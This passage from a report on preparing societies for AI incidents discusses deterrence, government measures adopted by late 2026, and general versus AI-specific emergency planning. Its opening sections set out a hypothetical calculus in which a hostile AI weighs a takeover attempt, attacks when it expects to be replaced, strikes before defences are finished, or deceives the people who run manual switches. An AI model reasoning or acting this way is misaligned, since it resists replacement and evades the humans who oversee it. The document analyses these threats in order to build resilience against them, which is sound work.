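Gruetzemacher claims that a society's resilience might also discourage a hostile AI from attacking. The AI would find it harder to plan a takeover, and it would have more reason to believe that people would shut down the networks and power it needs.

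Better preparation can deter an AI that weighs its chances and has something to lose. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, staying quiet at 20, and a failed attempt at 0. If an attack has a 30% chance of success, its expected value is 30, so the AI attacks. If better preparation cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value falls to 10, and the AI does better by staying quiet.

The result changes if developers are about to replace the AI. It then gains nothing by staying quiet, so even a 10% chance of success is better than none. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems that expect replacement soon "may take significant risks". This situation is not rare, because developers replace their models often.

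Preparation could also change when or how an AI acts. An AI that knew people were installing manual switches might attack before they finished, or hide for longer and try to weaken the preparations first. Defences can deter an AI only if it knows about them and judges them correctly, so an AI that overrated its chances would not be deterred. Deterrence also cannot prevent accidents, because they involve no decision to attack.

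Nobody has tested whether an AI would respond to a society's stocks of food or spare parts, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this realistically. Such stocks might deter an attack, but they are worth having even if they don't. For example, a hospital with fuel can keep treating patients.

### What governments have adopted

Governments had agreed much more about AI incidents by late 2026 than they had put into force. The main exceptions concern reporting and emergency planning by the companies that build or run AI systems:

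| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary code that covers loss of control |
| Chinese guide to emergencies in generative AI services | September 2025 | Issued by a national standards committee |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | Law that requires reports of critical safety incidents |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Bill in Congress |
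| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Appeal by national leaders |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Signed declaration |

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in the European code, the Californian law and the bill in Congress, but that policymakers still don't agree on what the term means. China treats AI security incidents as emergencies, alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open who would have the authority to carry it out.

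In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Their non-binding statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the president of Finland, also asks United Nations members to "explore creating" an international institution that could bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

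The Paris Call, which France hosted on 9 November, goes somewhat further. Its signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The details are weaker than that commitment, because the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for an alert and does not specify who must send one.

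In the declaration, developers made a firmer commitment to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. These methods would not work on stolen copies or on open-weight models running on other people's computers. The declaration also contains no commitment to keep food and water supplies or hospitals running during a shutdown.

Lists of the declaration's signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The extra countries may have joined later, since the declaration is open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta,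 and an alert system without them could miss an incident at some of the world's largest AI developers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

### General preparedness and AI-specific plans

Emergency funds can go toward things that help in any disaster, such as stored fuel and spare parts, or toward plans written specifically for AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a strong case for general preparation. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, most of them well short of a catastrophe. He argues that measures that make a society more resilient usually work even if no one knows who or what caused the damage. This avoids the difficulty that divided the Robot Insurgency participants over China.

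General measures are also useful if an AI emergency never happens. A power company that can still run its grid by hand is better prepared for a storm, a software fault or a human attack. Better defences against disease would help in a natural pandemic. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore support these measures for other reasons.

However, fuel and spare parts would not solve some of the problems an AI incident would cause. Jackson compares a power cut caused by a thunderstorm with one caused by an AI. After the storm, crews clear trees and repair lines. If an AI caused the power cut, the lines may be undamaged, but someone may have to stop the AI and then remove what he calls "information debris" from the power company's computers.

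Legal authority is another gap. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear who may cut off a data centre because an AI running there seems to be disrupting a town's water supply. Even with that authority, responders might not know what to turn off, because many customers share the same data centre. Jackson warns that without preparation it could be impossible to work this out in time. He suggests that data centres build in a way to stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's, and that local officials check their legal powers before an incident.

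Gruetzemacher adds that defences designed against human attackers may be too weak for an advanced AI. This matters most for protections that rely on software, although an AI could also try to deceive the people in charge of manual switches or food reserves.

General preparedness deserves most of the money, because stockpiles, generators and trained crews are expensive and useful in every kind of emergency. AI-specific plans can be much cheaper. A government could decide who may order a data centre to shut down, set a threshold for declaring an emergency, and keep a printed list of people to call at AI companies and power companies.
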